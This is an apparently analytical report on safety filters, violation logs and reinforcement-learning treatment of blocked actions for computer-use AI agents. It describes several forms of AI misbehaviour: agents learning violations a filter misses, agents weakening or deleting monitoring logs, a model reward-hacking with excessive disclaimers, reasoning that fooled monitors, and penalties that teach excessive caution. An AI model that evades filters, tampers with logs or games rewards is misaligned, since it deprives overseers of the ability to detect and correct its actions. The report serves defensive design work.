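Here H(τ) is the number of harmful actions in the sample that score at or below τ and would therefore run. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and runs. With 1,075 labelled actions and α set to 5 percent, the threshold can let through at most 52 harmful ones. This guarantees that the probability of the next action being both harmful and allowed is at most α, averaged over repeated samples.

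The budget is a share of all proposed actions, not of the dangerous ones. In the earlier illustration, only 0.5 percent of actions were dangerous, so a filter that blocked nothing would meet a 5 percent budget. A budget of 0.1 percent would be more useful, but the rule needs at least 999 labelled actions to satisfy it, even if no harmful action gets through. Every harmful action also counts equally in the guarantee, whether it changes a minor setting or empties a bank account.

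CORA's guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled actions and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is plausible if the agent and its tasks stay the same, and CORA treats the agent as fixed. But an agent in training changes with every update and starts to propose different actions, so the labelled actions no longer represent its behaviour. As with vivo's audit, training may also favour the harmful actions that the filter misses.

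Feng and colleagues offer a weighted version for when the mix of apps changes, but do not claim that it always restores the original guarantee. The developer could recalibrate after each update, but would have to label a fresh sample of around a thousand actions every time. That would be nearly as much work as reviewing a full round of vivo's training by hand.

On 1,075 held-out actions with a 5 percent budget, the threshold let 90 percent of the actions run, and 2.42 percent of all actions were both harmful and allowed. In another experiment, which used the same threshold but included the second model's decisions, that figure was 5.67 percent, above the budget. The share of actions that ran rose to 93.3 percent, probably because the second model, whose decisions the guarantee doesn't cover, released some that the threshold had stopped.

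CORA's false-block results vary widely. On 150 harmless tasks written for the study, it intervened on 0.42 percent of steps. On MobileRisk, it flagged 53.9 percent of the safe runs and missed 23.5 percent of the unsafe ones. The main results do not measure delay.

### Harmless requests that lead to harm

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks in which every request is harmless and the harm comes from the surroundings or the result. For example, a link might lead to a fake login page, or a document the user wants to forward might contain passwords.

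Each agent had three attempts at each task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm at least once in 73 percent of the tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus in 48 percent, and every open-source agent in more than 90 percent. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may cause harm less often. But a filter that checks only the request would let all 300 tasks through, however good the filter's model was.

The Claude models rarely became more cautious as a task went on. When they refused, they almost always did so at the first step. An external filter therefore has to keep checking after the agent has started work.

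The filter should also receive the user's original request. Some systems use one model to divide a task into parts and another to carry them out. On 43 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 28 percent when it received the original request and in 79 percent when it received the list of parts. An instruction to type a username looks harmless without the rest of the plan, so a filter that checked only the parts would probably miss the danger too.

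Sometimes nothing on the screen shows that an action is dangerous. In the tasks with malicious code, the Claude models read a project's instructions and ran its setup scripts without first opening the scripts. A filter can't detect harmful code in a file it never receives, but it could require approval before the agent runs code that nobody has inspected.

Ding and colleagues also tested MirrorGuard, a filter that monitors the agent's reasoning and rewrites that reasoning when it detects a risk. In a set of 50 especially difficult tasks, the share that involved harm fell from 100 to 24 percent for one agent and from 96 to 70 percent for another. But MirrorGuard refused 17 of the 36 ordinary tasks in a separate set.

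In OSGuard, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested four filters on 324 individual actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best filter, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9 percent of the actions correctly and made no mistakes on those from ordinary tasks. On the 58 actions from tasks with altered surroundings, no filter got more than 57 percent right.

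One of those tasks is to clear the user's YouTube history from a browser history that also contains entries from other sites. Deleting everything completes the task but destroys records that the user wanted to keep. As with the three orders, the filter has to compare the scope of the action with that of the request.

The best filter scored high on individual actions but made the agent only slightly safer when it supervised all 45 of these tasks. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. The filter turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

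### What each filter needs

| Filter | Information it needs | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| InfraMind's list | A recognisable picture of the control | A dangerous button that isn't on the list, or a permitted button used on the wrong item |
| Reversibility classes | The operation's name and details | A wrong action that is easy to undo, or one with the wrong label |
| MobileGrail | The request, the screen, recent steps and its own memory | Harm that depends on something missing from both the screen and the memory |
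| SeerGuard | The screen and the proposed action | A normal-looking action that the user didn't ask for |
| CORA | The request, the screen, the history and labelled actions from the current agent | A harmful action with a low risk score |

Limits on the account also make dangerous actions easier to recognise. If the agent cannot make payments, the filter can focus on messages, deletions and changes to settings.

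A fast check could also examine every tap and send only the doubtful ones to a slower judge. The fast check would have to flag every control that might commit an action, such as a payment, and every control it didn't recognise. This would save time on scrolling and searching while leaving the slower judge to decide whether a payment is right.

The tests of MobileGrail, SeerGuard and CORA all used agents that had finished training, so their results can't substitute for the unpublished error rates of vivo's safety audit.

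## What a violation log should record, and how it is used

To learn how often its safety audit makes mistakes, vivo would need to know what the agent proposed, what the audit decided and what happened next. A violation log can record much of this if each entry has enough detail for a reviewer to judge the case weeks later.

### What one entry contains

Suppose the agent has cancelled the headphones order, and the filter then blocks it from clicking Cancel beside a second order, for a kettle. The table gives a sample log entry for the blocked click and compares it with the records of two existing systems. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* lists what Xiaomi archives from every run on its phones. Feng and colleagues describe the logs they collected to train and test CORA.

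| Field | Sample entry | Xiaomi | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Cancel my headphones order", attempt 3 of 8, step 9 | Task description | User's goal |
| Screen before the action | Headphones cancelled, kettle and lamp still on order | Screenshot | Screenshot and list of controls |
| Proposed action | Click on "Cancel" beside the kettle, with coordinates | Action | Action |
| Rule and version | "Change only the orders the user named", version 3 | Not listed | Not listed, but harmful steps can have a harm type |
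| Filter's verdict | Block, because the user did not name the kettle | Not listed | Not listed, but each step has a harm label |
| Whether the action ran | No | Execution status | Proposed and executed actions, logged separately |
| Result | No new screen; the agent received a notice of the block | Later screenshots | Later screenshots |
| Account state | Test account 12, kettle and lamp on order before and after | App and account state | Not listed |

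The entry should also include the time and the versions of the model and the filter, since training changes the model with every update. The logging program should save the proposal and the verdict before the action can run, and add the result afterwards. If the phone crashes in between, the log will still contain the attempt.

On a real account, the result of an action can be hard to establish. A shop may process a cancellation even though the next page fails to load. The log entry should therefore name the source of the recorded account state, such as the order page or a confirmation email.

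Xiaomi's archive also records an exception type, one of the 14 situations in which its agent should stop or hand over control. The company condensed these from more than 50 causes, and they include a search with no results and an action repeated without effect. These types describe why an agent stopped, but an agent that breaks a rule may carry on. If the shop let the agent cancel all three orders without further checks, none of the 14 types would apply.

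The people who labelled steps for harm in CORA could use the goal, the screen and the proposed action, but not anything that happened later. This is a fair way to judge a filter, which also has to decide without knowing the outcome. A reviewer assessing the damage needs to know the outcome too, so the log should record the damage separately from the judgement of the proposed action.

Entries from the same task should also be linked. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), which studies AI workflows in regulated businesses, describes cases where every step passes its own check but the steps together break the rules. One type is the cumulative sum. If a rule caps spending at $100 a day, two $60 purchases on the same day would each pass the check but together exceed the cap.

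### Why the rule's wording belongs in the entry

Some apparent violations come from unclear rules. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the customer-service rules in τ²-bench, a test in which agents handle requests to an airline and a shop. One airline rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, while another lets passengers on any fare change cabin. Neither rule settles whether an agent may upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight, but the benchmark accepts only one answer.

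Gaps like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Three models succeeded in 37 percent of their attempts at those seven, compared with 51 percent on the rest. The model that did best on the unaffected tasks had the largest drop, about 32 percentage points, which would be unexpected if the seven tasks were simply harder. A later version of the benchmark fixed the tasks one at a time without changing the rules, so it allows the upgrade trick in one task but not in another under the same rule.

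The sample rule, "Change only the orders the user named," also leaves unclear whether the agent may cancel both items if the headphones are in the same order as a carrying case. When many entries cite the same rule and reviewers disagree about them, the developer should reread the rule before attributing the violations to the model. If the developer rewords the rule, the version number shows whether a later drop in violations came from the agent or from the new wording.

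The shop tasks in τ²-bench also had ambiguous rules, but these caused no failures because the software rejected the disputed actions whichever way the agent read the rule. A limit built into the account could likewise make some unclear rules harmless.

### Attempted, blocked and carried out

An agent attempts a violation when it proposes an action that breaks a rule. If the filter blocks the action, the violation is attempted but not carried out. Leaving aside actions that fail for other reasons,

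$$\text{attempted} = \text{blocked} + \text{carried out}$$

A developer who watches only the harm done can miss a change in the agent. Take two training rounds of 1,280 actions each, with invented numbers:

| | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations attempted | 20 | 60 |
| Violations blocked | 16 | 57 |
| Violations carried out | 4 | 3 |

Between the two rounds, the developer improved the filter so that it catches 95 percent of violations instead of 80 percent. The agent carried out three violations in the second round, down from four in the first, although it attempted three times as many. If an app's redesign lowered the filter's catch rate to 80 percent again, the agent would carry out 12 violations in a round.

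The number of blocks can also be misleading. If the filter stops 5 percent of harmless actions, round 1 contains 63 false blocks in addition to the 16 correct ones. Blocks could rise because the agent got worse, because the filter catches more violations, or because it stops more harmless actions, and somebody has to review the blocks to find out which.

Missed violations are harder to count because the filter does not flag them, so the developer has to check actions that it allowed. A random sample of 100 allowed actions from round 10 would have less than a one-in-four chance of including any of the three missed violations. It makes more sense to check every payment, message and deletion, and to compare the account's final state with the state the task should have produced.

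Programs can help with this review, but their accuracy figures can be misleading. The *CUAStepBench Leaderboard*, which ranks automatic judges of computer-use agents' steps, notes that bad steps are rare. A judge can therefore be right about most steps and still catch few of the errors.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) measures how often an agent completes a task correctly but makes a change without first looking up information the rules required it to check. On airline tasks, this was true of 25.4 percent of the changes made by a basic agent, 32.5 percent with a guard called PolicyGuard and 15.6 percent with PolicyGuide. The measure leaves out blocked attempts, so it can't show whether either system changed how often the agent tried to skip a check.

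### Completing a task within the rules

A benchmark can combine success and compliance in one score. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) has 375 tasks for three business web applications, with 3,057 rules attached. The rules fall into six groups, including asking for consent, staying within permitted areas and not inventing data. A program checks the recorded trajectory for breaches, for example by looking for a message to the user before a deletion.

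The main score is Completion under Policy, or CuP:

$$\mathrm{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_d V_{t,d} = 0\right]$$

T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 if not, and V counts its violations in each group of rules d. The bracketed term is 1 only when there were no violations at all, so one breach cancels the credit for the task. A separate Risk Ratio divides the violations in a group by the number of rules in that group:

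$$\mathrm{RiskRatio}_d = \frac{\sum_t V_{t,d}}{P_d}$$

where P is the number of rules. Eight breaches of 40 consent rules would give a ratio of 0.2. The ratio includes violations from failed tasks, which CuP scores as zero whether or not the agent broke a rule.

Levy and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3 percent of the tasks, but only 15.0 percent without breaking a rule (the CuP score), so about 38 percent of the completed tasks involved a violation. CuP fell from 18.2 percent on tasks with one rule to 7.1 percent on those with the most rules. The agent with the smallest gap between its completion rate and its CuP was also the weakest, and the researchers think it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter.

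These scores count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. When an agent had to succeed and comply in all three, the scores fell to between 2 and 5 percent. The stricter measure is closer to what matters on a real account, where any bad attempts would also have taken effect.

*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.4-mini agent on two of the three applications. The agent completed 17.5 percent of the tasks, and 14.2 percent without a violation. With SkillHarness, the paper's system for saving reusable procedures from earlier runs, those figures rose to 38.9 and 31.3 percent. About one in five completed tasks involved a violation with or without the system, so as the agent completed more tasks, those completed with a violation rose from 3.3 to 7.6 percent of all tasks.

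ST-WebAgentBench tested its agents without a filter, so the agents carried out the forbidden actions they attempted. A developer who adds a filter has to decide whether a blocked violation should also cancel credit for the task. If it doesn't, an agent could attempt ten forbidden deletions, finish the task correctly and get full credit. Reporting one score that counts blocked violations and one that ignores them would avoid the problem.

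### Deciding what caused a failure

When an attempt fails, the developer has to know whether to change the model, the rules or the equipment. vivo checks the possible causes in a fixed order, a method the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* calls "cascaded attribution".

vivo begins with the environment. If a pop-up, a network fault, a missing permission or a crash explains the failure, the company doesn't count it against the model. It repairs the environment and collects the attempt again. Otherwise it looks for a mistake in its own materials. An ambiguous or contradictory task goes back for rewriting. If a checking rule failed a correct attempt, vivo fixes the rule and evaluates the attempt again. Only after ruling out both kinds of fault does vivo blame the model, for misreading the screen, losing track of the task or ignoring a restriction in the instruction.

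The order matters because different causes can leave nearly the same record. An attempt cut short by a lost connection can look like one in which the model lost track of which step it was on. If vivo blamed the model for both, it would produce training examples to correct a weakness the model might not have.

vivo does not assign blocked actions a place in this order. A block could easily pass for an environment fault, since the agent clicked and the expected screen never appeared. But then the model would escape blame and vivo would run the task again, perhaps with the same result. The automatic repairs might even treat the filter as the fault.

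Sorting blocks by cause would be better. A filter that crashed or timed out is an environment fault. A false block points to a faulty checking rule, and a task that the agent can't finish without breaking a rule is a faulty task. The remaining blocks are violations by the model. The kettle case is one of these, because the rule was clear and the agent had already done what the user asked. vivo's category for ignored restrictions covers only restrictions in the user's instruction, so the company would have to widen it to include its own safety rules.

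Automatically identifying the cause of a failure is still unreliable. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) reports that a program identified the cause correctly in 65.8 percent of cases when it could rerun the workflow from suspected points. It did worse without reruns, partly because noisy logs and surface symptoms led to wrong answers. Reruns are practical in a sandbox but risky on a real account.

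### Turning entries into training data

A log can also supply the passed and failed actions for preference tuning. In Verma's method, each filter verdict includes the action, the reason, the page's address, a fingerprint of the page's structure and the user's goal. Verma's program groups steps with the same goal, address and fingerprint, then pairs each passed action in a group with each failed one.

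Suppose an agent reaches the same list of orders in five attempts at the same goal. It clicks Cancel beside the headphones in three attempts and beside the kettle in two, which gives six pairs of one headphones click and one kettle click. A method called Direct Preference Optimization then uses these pairs to train the model to favour the headphones click on that page.

Verma pairs individual steps because a failed attempt is often mostly correct. If the program paired whole attempts, the model would learn to avoid the good steps in the failed attempt along with the bad one. Verma cites a measurement that pairing whole attempts lowered the success rate by about 6.5 percent.

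This approach needs the actions that passed, which a violation log leaves out, so the developer also has to keep the full trajectories. It also needs several attempts to reach an identical page. That is easy to arrange in a sandbox, but on a live shop, a new advert or changed layout could alter the fingerprint.

False blocks are a bigger risk. In the earlier example, where dangerous actions were rare, only about 9 percent of the filter's blocks were correct. A developer who trained on such a log without reviewing it would mostly teach the agent to avoid harmless actions.

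Chen and colleagues' SkillHarness uses violations without retraining the model. It turns them into "risk guards", conditions that must hold before the agent may reuse a saved procedure. For example, a guard might require the user's consent before the agent submits data. Of the 46 procedures the system saved, one broke the benchmark's safety rules, compared with 17 of 39 and 12 of 16 for two earlier systems. The guards cover only the kinds of risk the system met while learning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar risks can still get through.

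### How a search of the log can fail

Even when a record is complete, reviewers can miss a violation if they don't search the part that contains it. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, it used an AI agent to find the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident in it.

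Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the earlier one, although it would still miss an incident if the initial scan detected no sign of internet access.

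A log would be easier to search if every entry recorded which networks and accounts the agent could actually reach. The developer should measure this during the run, because the task description may be wrong about the agent's access, as it was in Anthropic's tests.

The agent's own explanation can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that these monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic also regretted that its first report made strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what they had written. A log should keep the agent's explanation, but a reviewer could judge the screen, the action and the result before reading it.

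### Personal data and tampering

Screenshots make a log entry useful, but they may also show home addresses, private messages and the names of people not involved in the training. vivo forbids its agent from saving passwords or card numbers in its notes and anonymises requests collected from outside sources, but neither measure removes personal details from screenshots. The log can also record a password that the agent types, so the logging program should mask it before saving the action.

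Masking everything would make some violations impossible to review. If an agent reads one recipient's name in a message and then sends money to someone else, a reviewer needs to see that the recipient changed. The program could replace each name with a code that stays the same throughout the task, such as "person A" or "person B". Test accounts with invented contacts and orders further reduce the personal information in the log, though messages from real people can still arrive. The developer should also restrict access to the original screenshots and delete them after the review.

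The agent must not be able to change the log. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch unsafe behaviour. An agent can damage the log without intending to deceive anyone. If it is asked to free up space on a phone and the log is a large file there, deleting the log may seem like a good way to do the task.

The program that writes the log should therefore run outside the machine that the agent controls, as Microsoft's controls for its SRE Agent now do. The program should be able to add entries but not edit or remove them, and the agent should have no login for the log's storage. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, which makes later changes or gaps easy to detect. If the logging program stops working, the filter should hold back any action that could change the account until the program is running again.

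## What the agent learns from a blocked action

When a filter blocks a payment during training, the money stays in the account, but the attempt is still part of the rollout. The agent may become more or less likely to repeat the attempt, depending on how the training program treats it. vivo sends every action on its training phones through a filter, but the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* does not explain how the company scores a rollout that contains a block.

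### What can happen after a block

The simplest way to handle a blocked action is to drop it and continue without telling the agent. The next screenshot shows the same page, as if the tap had missed the button. The agent may tap again, or try something else and finish the task.

The program can also tell the agent what happened. When the filter that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested blocks an action, it returns a short reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same screen, up to a fixed number of retries. For agents that call software tools, *MENTOR* (2026) returns the passage of the manual that the call violated and a suggested alternative. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) adds a standing instruction that if a filter interrupted the last action, the task isn't finished and the agent should follow the filter's guidance.

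*MENTOR* can also prevent an unsafe proposal by changing the probabilities of the next words as the model writes a tool call. It can rule out a tool by name only if every call to that tool would be unsafe. A computer-use agent uses the same "click" action for nearly everything, so the method would have to change the probabilities of the click coordinates instead.

Other treatments change the score or the update. The program can subtract reward for the attempt, end the rollout at the block, or leave the rollout out of the update. It can also combine treatments, such as ending the rollout and subtracting reward.

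### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to cancel the headphones order. Three succeed and earn a reward of 1. Three fail in ordinary ways, such as never finding the order, and earn 0. In the other two, the agent taps "Buy again" and the filter blocks the payment. The table gives the GRPO advantage of each kind of rollout under four treatments.

| Treatment of the two blocked rollouts | Success | Ordinary failure | Blocked rollout |
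|---|---|---|---|
| End with a reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| End with a penalty of −1 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Continue silently, and both then succeed | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Leave out of the update | +1.00 | −1.00 | None |

If blocked rollouts receive a reward of 0, training discourages the attempted payment as much as getting lost in the menus. Giving blocked rollouts −1 instead discourages the attempted payment more. However, training then discourages ordinary failures much less, because GRPO scores each rollout relative to the rest of its group.

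The silent block has the worst effect. After the tap on "Buy again" does nothing, the agent goes back, finds the headphones and cancels them. The final check passes because the right order was cancelled and no new payment was made, so the rollout gets the full reward. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that rollout, including the attempted purchase.

Telling the agent why it was blocked does not change this arithmetic. If the explanation helps both rollouts succeed, the attempted payments still get an advantage of +0.77. The agent could learn to propose the payment first and rely on the filter to correct it. One remedy is to subtract a smaller amount from rollouts that recover. With 0.5 subtracted, the two rollouts would each earn 0.5, equal to the group's average, so their advantage would be zero.

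If the program leaves the blocked rollouts out, the agent learns nothing from them. It also learns nothing if the filter blocks all eight rollouts and each gets the same penalty, however large.

vivo's own scoring would probably treat a silent block as a small waste of time. Its reward for a rollout is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

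where N_nec is the number of sub-goals the task needs, N_done is the number the agent reached, and T is the number of steps it took. An agent that reaches eight sub-goals in eight steps scores 1. If a blocked tap on "Buy again" counts as a ninth step, the score falls to about 0.94, the same as for one unnecessary scroll.

vivo's separate score for each step could correct this. Suppose the judge marks the other eight steps as necessary and the blocked tap as useless or harmful. After standardisation, the tap scores −2.83 either way, because standardising two values keeps only which is lower and how often each occurs. Against the +0.77 in the example, the tap's total would be negative if the weight on the step score were above about 0.27. The judge would still have to notice the tap, and it would not distinguish an attempted payment from a pointless scroll.

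### Training with a filter and then removing it

Researchers have compared some of these treatments directly, but in small simulated systems: a computer game, a balancing pendulum and a drone. None of the agents was a computer-use agent. The experiments are useful because the researchers could remove the filter afterwards and see what the agent had learned.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. At each crossing, a filter called a shield calculates how likely each turn is to lead to a collision within the next few steps, and blocks the risky ones. An uninformed shield only blocks turns, while an informed shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked turn, including turns the agent had not chosen.

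The rewards for one set of agents encouraged them to cut off the other snake, which is a risky way to win. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict, uninformed | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, informed | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, informed | 741 | 925 |

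All four agents did about equally well with a shield in place. Without one, the agent that had trained unshielded did best. Penalties helped the others, but not enough for them to match it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to turns that might lead to a crash later, while the unshielded agent experienced actual crashes.

The figures appear to come from one trained agent per setting, so luck in training may account for part of the differences. The unshielded agent also learned by crashing, which in Snake only ends the game. On a real shopping account, the equivalent would be letting mistaken purchases go through. A developer could reproduce the unshielded training more safely in a mock shop, where the agent can buy the wrong headphones and get a low score without spending anyone's money.

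In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) found a much larger effect with an agent that had to balance a simulated pendulum. The program intervened whenever the agent proposed an action from which a backup controller might not be able to recover. In one version of training, it replaced the action with a safe one, trained the agent on the replacement and continued the attempt. In the other, it trained the agent on its own proposal with a penalty, then used safe actions to end the attempt.

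The researchers trained agents both ways with two learning algorithms, for a million steps each, and tested them from 1,000 starting positions. Every agent trained on replacements proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. The agents trained with penalties never did, and kept the pendulum under control for the full 500 steps. Choosing the replacements at random did not help.

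An agent that trains only on the replacements never learns that its own proposals were bad. But the two versions differed both in the penalty and in whether the attempt ended, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

In a second test, Phan and colleagues retrained a simulated rover while it was in use. When its controller proposed an unsafe move, the backup took over, and a simulation computed what the proposed move would have done. In 1,000 test runs, the original controller triggered the filter in 100 and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, the controller triggered the filter in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. For a computer-use agent, a mock app could serve as the simulation by carrying out the action that the filter had stopped on the real account.

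*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) has the clearest measurement of an agent's dependence on a filter. The researchers trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight while a filter corrected any unsafe command. The agent lost reward in proportion to the square of the correction, and they varied the weight of this penalty. The maximum score was 250.

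| Penalty weight | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty, the drone flew well only because the filter kept correcting it. With a penalty weight of 10 or more, it flew equally well on its own. Every version still broke some of the limits without the filter, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations. During training, the filter reduced the share of steps that broke a limit from about 83 percent to 0.2 percent.

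*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that penalties worked best. It compared ways of learning from corrected actions on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five algorithms with ten runs each. Agents that trained on their own proposed actions with a penalty earned the most reward and needed the fewest corrections. When the filter substituted a safe action, training on the substitute made agents worse, especially with PPO, an algorithm that assumes its training data comes from the agent's current behaviour. GRPO also learns from fresh rollouts, so training on substitutes would probably work poorly with it too.

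These results are good evidence that blocking alone can leave an agent dependent on the filter, but weaker evidence about how large a penalty a computer-use agent needs. The pendulum and drone agents started with no knowledge of crashes, whereas a language model's training data probably included a lot of text about unwanted purchases. The filters also had a model of how the pendulum or drone moves, and no filter has a comparable model of an online shop.

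### Why a larger penalty may not help

Raising the penalty has a limited effect under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group. In the example of eight rollouts, a penalty of −10 gives the blocked rollouts −1.72, not much lower than the −1.44 they get with a penalty of −1. However large the penalty, they can never fall below −1.73. With the −10 penalty, successes get +0.68 and ordinary failures get +0.47, so training encourages failing to find the order almost as much as cancelling it.

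*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger penalties on three small language models that carry out business tasks by calling tools. Every request in its benchmark, SafeTask, is harmless, but in about 12 percent of attempts a hidden hazard makes the obvious action destructive. The agent can avoid the harm by checking first, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

Before reinforcement learning, the models caused harm in 79 to 92 percent of the attempts that involved a hazard. After GRPO, they caused harm in at least 99 percent. The rate was 98 to 99 percent with penalties four times as large, and 94 to 96 percent with penalties eight times as large. Another version of GRPO set a limit on the harm rate and increased the penalty while the agent exceeded it, but the rate was still at least 97 percent.

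Dong and colleagues also point out that the penalty has no effect on groups in which nothing goes wrong. In those groups, the rollouts that skipped the check score slightly higher, so training favours skipping it. If a shopping agent attempted an unwanted payment in 1 rollout out of 200, the penalty would affect only about 4 percent of groups of eight rollouts.

Their alternative, TAP, gives more weight to the worst rollouts in a group. It starts with the ordinary GRPO advantage, zᵢ, and converts it as follows:

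$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}, \qquad A_i = 1 - G\,w_i$$

G is the number of rollouts, and β is set to −2, so the weight wᵢ grows quickly as the score falls. On SafeTask, TAP reduced harm to between 57 and 82 percent of hazardous attempts, which is still far too high for an agent on a real account. The models still completed at least 94 percent of the safe tasks. On a second benchmark, one of the three models learned to ask permission almost every time and caused no harm.

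TAP also needs careful scoring. In the group of eight with a penalty of −1, it would give blocked rollouts −2.56, successes +0.98 and ordinary failures +0.73. Dong and colleagues argue that their agents do not learn to give up, because refusing or failing to finish also earns a low reward. A developer who scores failures as 0 and blocks as −1 would lose some protection against agents learning to give up.

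These experiments used no filter, and the agents lost reward only when harm occurred. A filter could do better by blocking every deletion the agent had not checked, whether or not the hazard was present. The agent would then lose reward for a common habit instead of a rare accident. None of these studies tested this approach on a computer-use agent.

### Teaching too much caution

A penalty can also make the agent avoid actions it should take. Most of a filter's blocks may be false, so subtracting reward for every block could mostly punish harmless steps. If the false blocks cluster on checkout pages, the agent may learn to avoid checkouts even when the user asks it to buy something. It might also hand control back to the user too early.

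In the drone experiment, the heaviest penalty lowered the score with the filter from 214.1 to 202.4. The difference is smaller than the variation between flights. A drone that follows its path a little less closely is still useful, but a shopping agent can't do much of its job if it won't open a checkout page.

Reviewing each block before applying a penalty would help, and may be practical. In the earlier example of a training round with 16 correct blocks and 63 false ones, a person who spent ten seconds on each block would finish in about 13 minutes, far less time than reviewing every action would take. The update would have to wait for the person to finish, or a slower and more accurate judge could do the review instead. The program could then apply no penalty for false blocks, and leave out rollouts in which a false block prevented the agent from finishing.

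*Beyond Task Completion* avoids having to choose a penalty size by using imitation to teach the agent how to continue safely and when to refuse. It then uses reinforcement learning only on ordinary tasks whose results a program can check. The developer still needs to find out whether this later training weakens the caution the agent learned earlier.

### Learning to avoid the filter

An agent that stops breaking a rule gets the same reward as one that keeps breaking it in a way that the filter misses and the final score doesn't count. Suppose the filter blocks a purchase made with "Buy again" but misses the same purchase made through the shopping cart. If the final score doesn't count the unwanted purchase, the agent loses reward for using "Buy again" but earns the full amount for using the cart. Training then favours the cart, even if the agent has no intention to deceive anyone.

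Penalizing blocked actions increases the pressure on the agent to learn violations that the filter misses. Excluding blocked rollouts from training does not remove this pressure, because training can still reward those violations. The developer therefore needs another way to find them, such as a score that counts unwanted changes to the account.

Anthropic took this risk into account when it added new monitoring in August 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, if a classifier flags an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitoring. It gives no further details or results, so other developers can't copy the change.

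Anthropic's earlier training gives this concern some support. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was exploiting its rewards. One reward was meant to encourage honesty, and the model had been earning it by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide its actual reasoning.

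A developer could keep one check separate from training, such as a program that compares the account before and after each rollout and reports unexpected purchases without affecting the score. If blocks fell while unexpected purchases stayed the same, the agent would probably be getting past the filter more often, not behaving better. The developer should then repair the filter or the score, because training harder against the same filter could make the problem worse.

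### Keeping the filter after release

An agent may come to depend on the filter, and one answer is never to remove it. vivo, for example, ships the safety audit it uses in training. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one after deployment.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give a mathematical argument for this. They treat the filter as part of the environment. If the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter carries out φ(s, a), and a perfect filter satisfies two conditions:

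$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Here 𝒜_safe(s) is the set of actions that keep the system safe now and leave it able to stay safe later. The filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves safe ones unchanged. Oh and colleagues prove that if an agent learns the best behaviour with such a filter and keeps using the filter, it performs as well as the best agent that is always safe. The agent can keep proposing unsafe actions without affecting safety.

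In tests on two tasks with a simulated car, one filter simulated each move and checked that the car could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in training, and the agents scored as well as or better than those trained by other methods. Another filter relied on a learned estimate of danger and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

The filters available for computer-use agents miss some dangerous actions and block many harmless ones, so the agent's own habits still matter. Suppose an agent attempts an unwanted payment in 10 of every 100 tasks and the filter misses 3.4 percent of those attempts. About 34 payments would go through in every 10,000 tasks. If training reduced the attempts to 1 in every 100 tasks, about 3 would go through.

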